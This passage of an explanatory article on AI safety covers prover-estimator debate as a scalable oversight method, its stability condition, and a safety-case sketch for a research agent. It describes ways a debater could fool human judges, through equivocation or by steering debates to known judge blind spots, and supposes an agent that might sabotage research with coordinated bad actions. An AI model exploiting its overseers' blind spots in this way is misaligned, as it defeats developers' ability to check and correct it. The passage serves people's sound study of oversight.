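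An honest prover needs a further condition, called stability, because Bob could otherwise defeat a good argument by shaving a little off many probabilities. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies find this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8 percent chance of being wrong. For a proof with 50 steps that must all be right, ρ is 50, so the same 2 percent chance of error per step gives a limit of 100 percent, which is no guarantee. The protocol rejects such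 arguments even when they are sound.

Three of the authors corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability, but the corrected theorem still takes human judgment as given. A statement at the bottom of the argument counts as true if the human judge would call it true. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, the protocol would reward the answer that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

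The new format could still affect how well fallacies work. The human judge sees one narrow claim instead of a series of speeches, which probably leaves less room for straw men and appeals to emotion. But Bob replies with probabilities rather than counterarguments, so he never explains to the judge why an inference is bad.

The format is also vulnerable to equivocation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) points out that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and each part would look fine to a judge who saw only that part. Some other protocols can catch this by questioning a debater about several parts of the argument, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

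### Allowing for a few systematic errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a partial remedy for judges who are wrong about a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, may choose a small share of possible questions in advance and decide the judge's answers to them. Alice can then win only with an argument that survives that many errors.

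In the prime example, a share of one in a million lets Bob overrule the judge about one number. He can choose 91 and defeat the false count of 78,499, but he can also choose 97, which is prime, declare that it isn't, and defeat the true count of 78,498. One error is enough to defeat an exact count, but Alice can still defend the claim that there are *at least* 78,000 primes, because she knows which number Bob has chosen and can leave it out.

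The remedy also depends on which questions the judge faces. If a judge is wrong about only one number in a million, say 91, trained debaters could still steer every debate to 91, and the judge would be wrong every time. Irving notes that developers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. But developers would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly, which is hard to check when nobody knows the answers.

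### What a safety case requires of judges

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
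2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent will not become much less accurate once it is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Biased judges threaten the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they require a limit only on systematic ones. Because a model would imitate the human judges to save time, they limit both how far the humans' judgments can be from the truth and how far the model's can be from the humans'.

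Trial debates could provide some of the evidence. Researchers can compare verdicts with known answers in mathematics, and in other subjects they can at least check whether judges show known biases. But good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and people may have undiscovered biases. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and suggest giving judges better tools or letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong.

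The safety case restricts the agent to technical questions, partly on the expectation that people will be less biased about those than about moral ones. That expectation may be optimistic. Irving, a co-author of the safety case, has remarked that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work," and an AI research agent might be asked to evaluate such schemes. The post *automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. If ten experiments share a faulty method, for example, they may look like ten separate reasons to believe a result but provide little more evidence than one.

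The fourth claim also becomes harder to defend if errors are systematic. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and the judges mistakenly allow a bad one 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes were random, the ten bad actions would probably have little to do with one another, but an agent that knew the judges' blind spot could choose all ten to serve the same plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst possible result from every error, which limits their argument to settings where even ten deliberately chosen bad actions could not cause a disaster.
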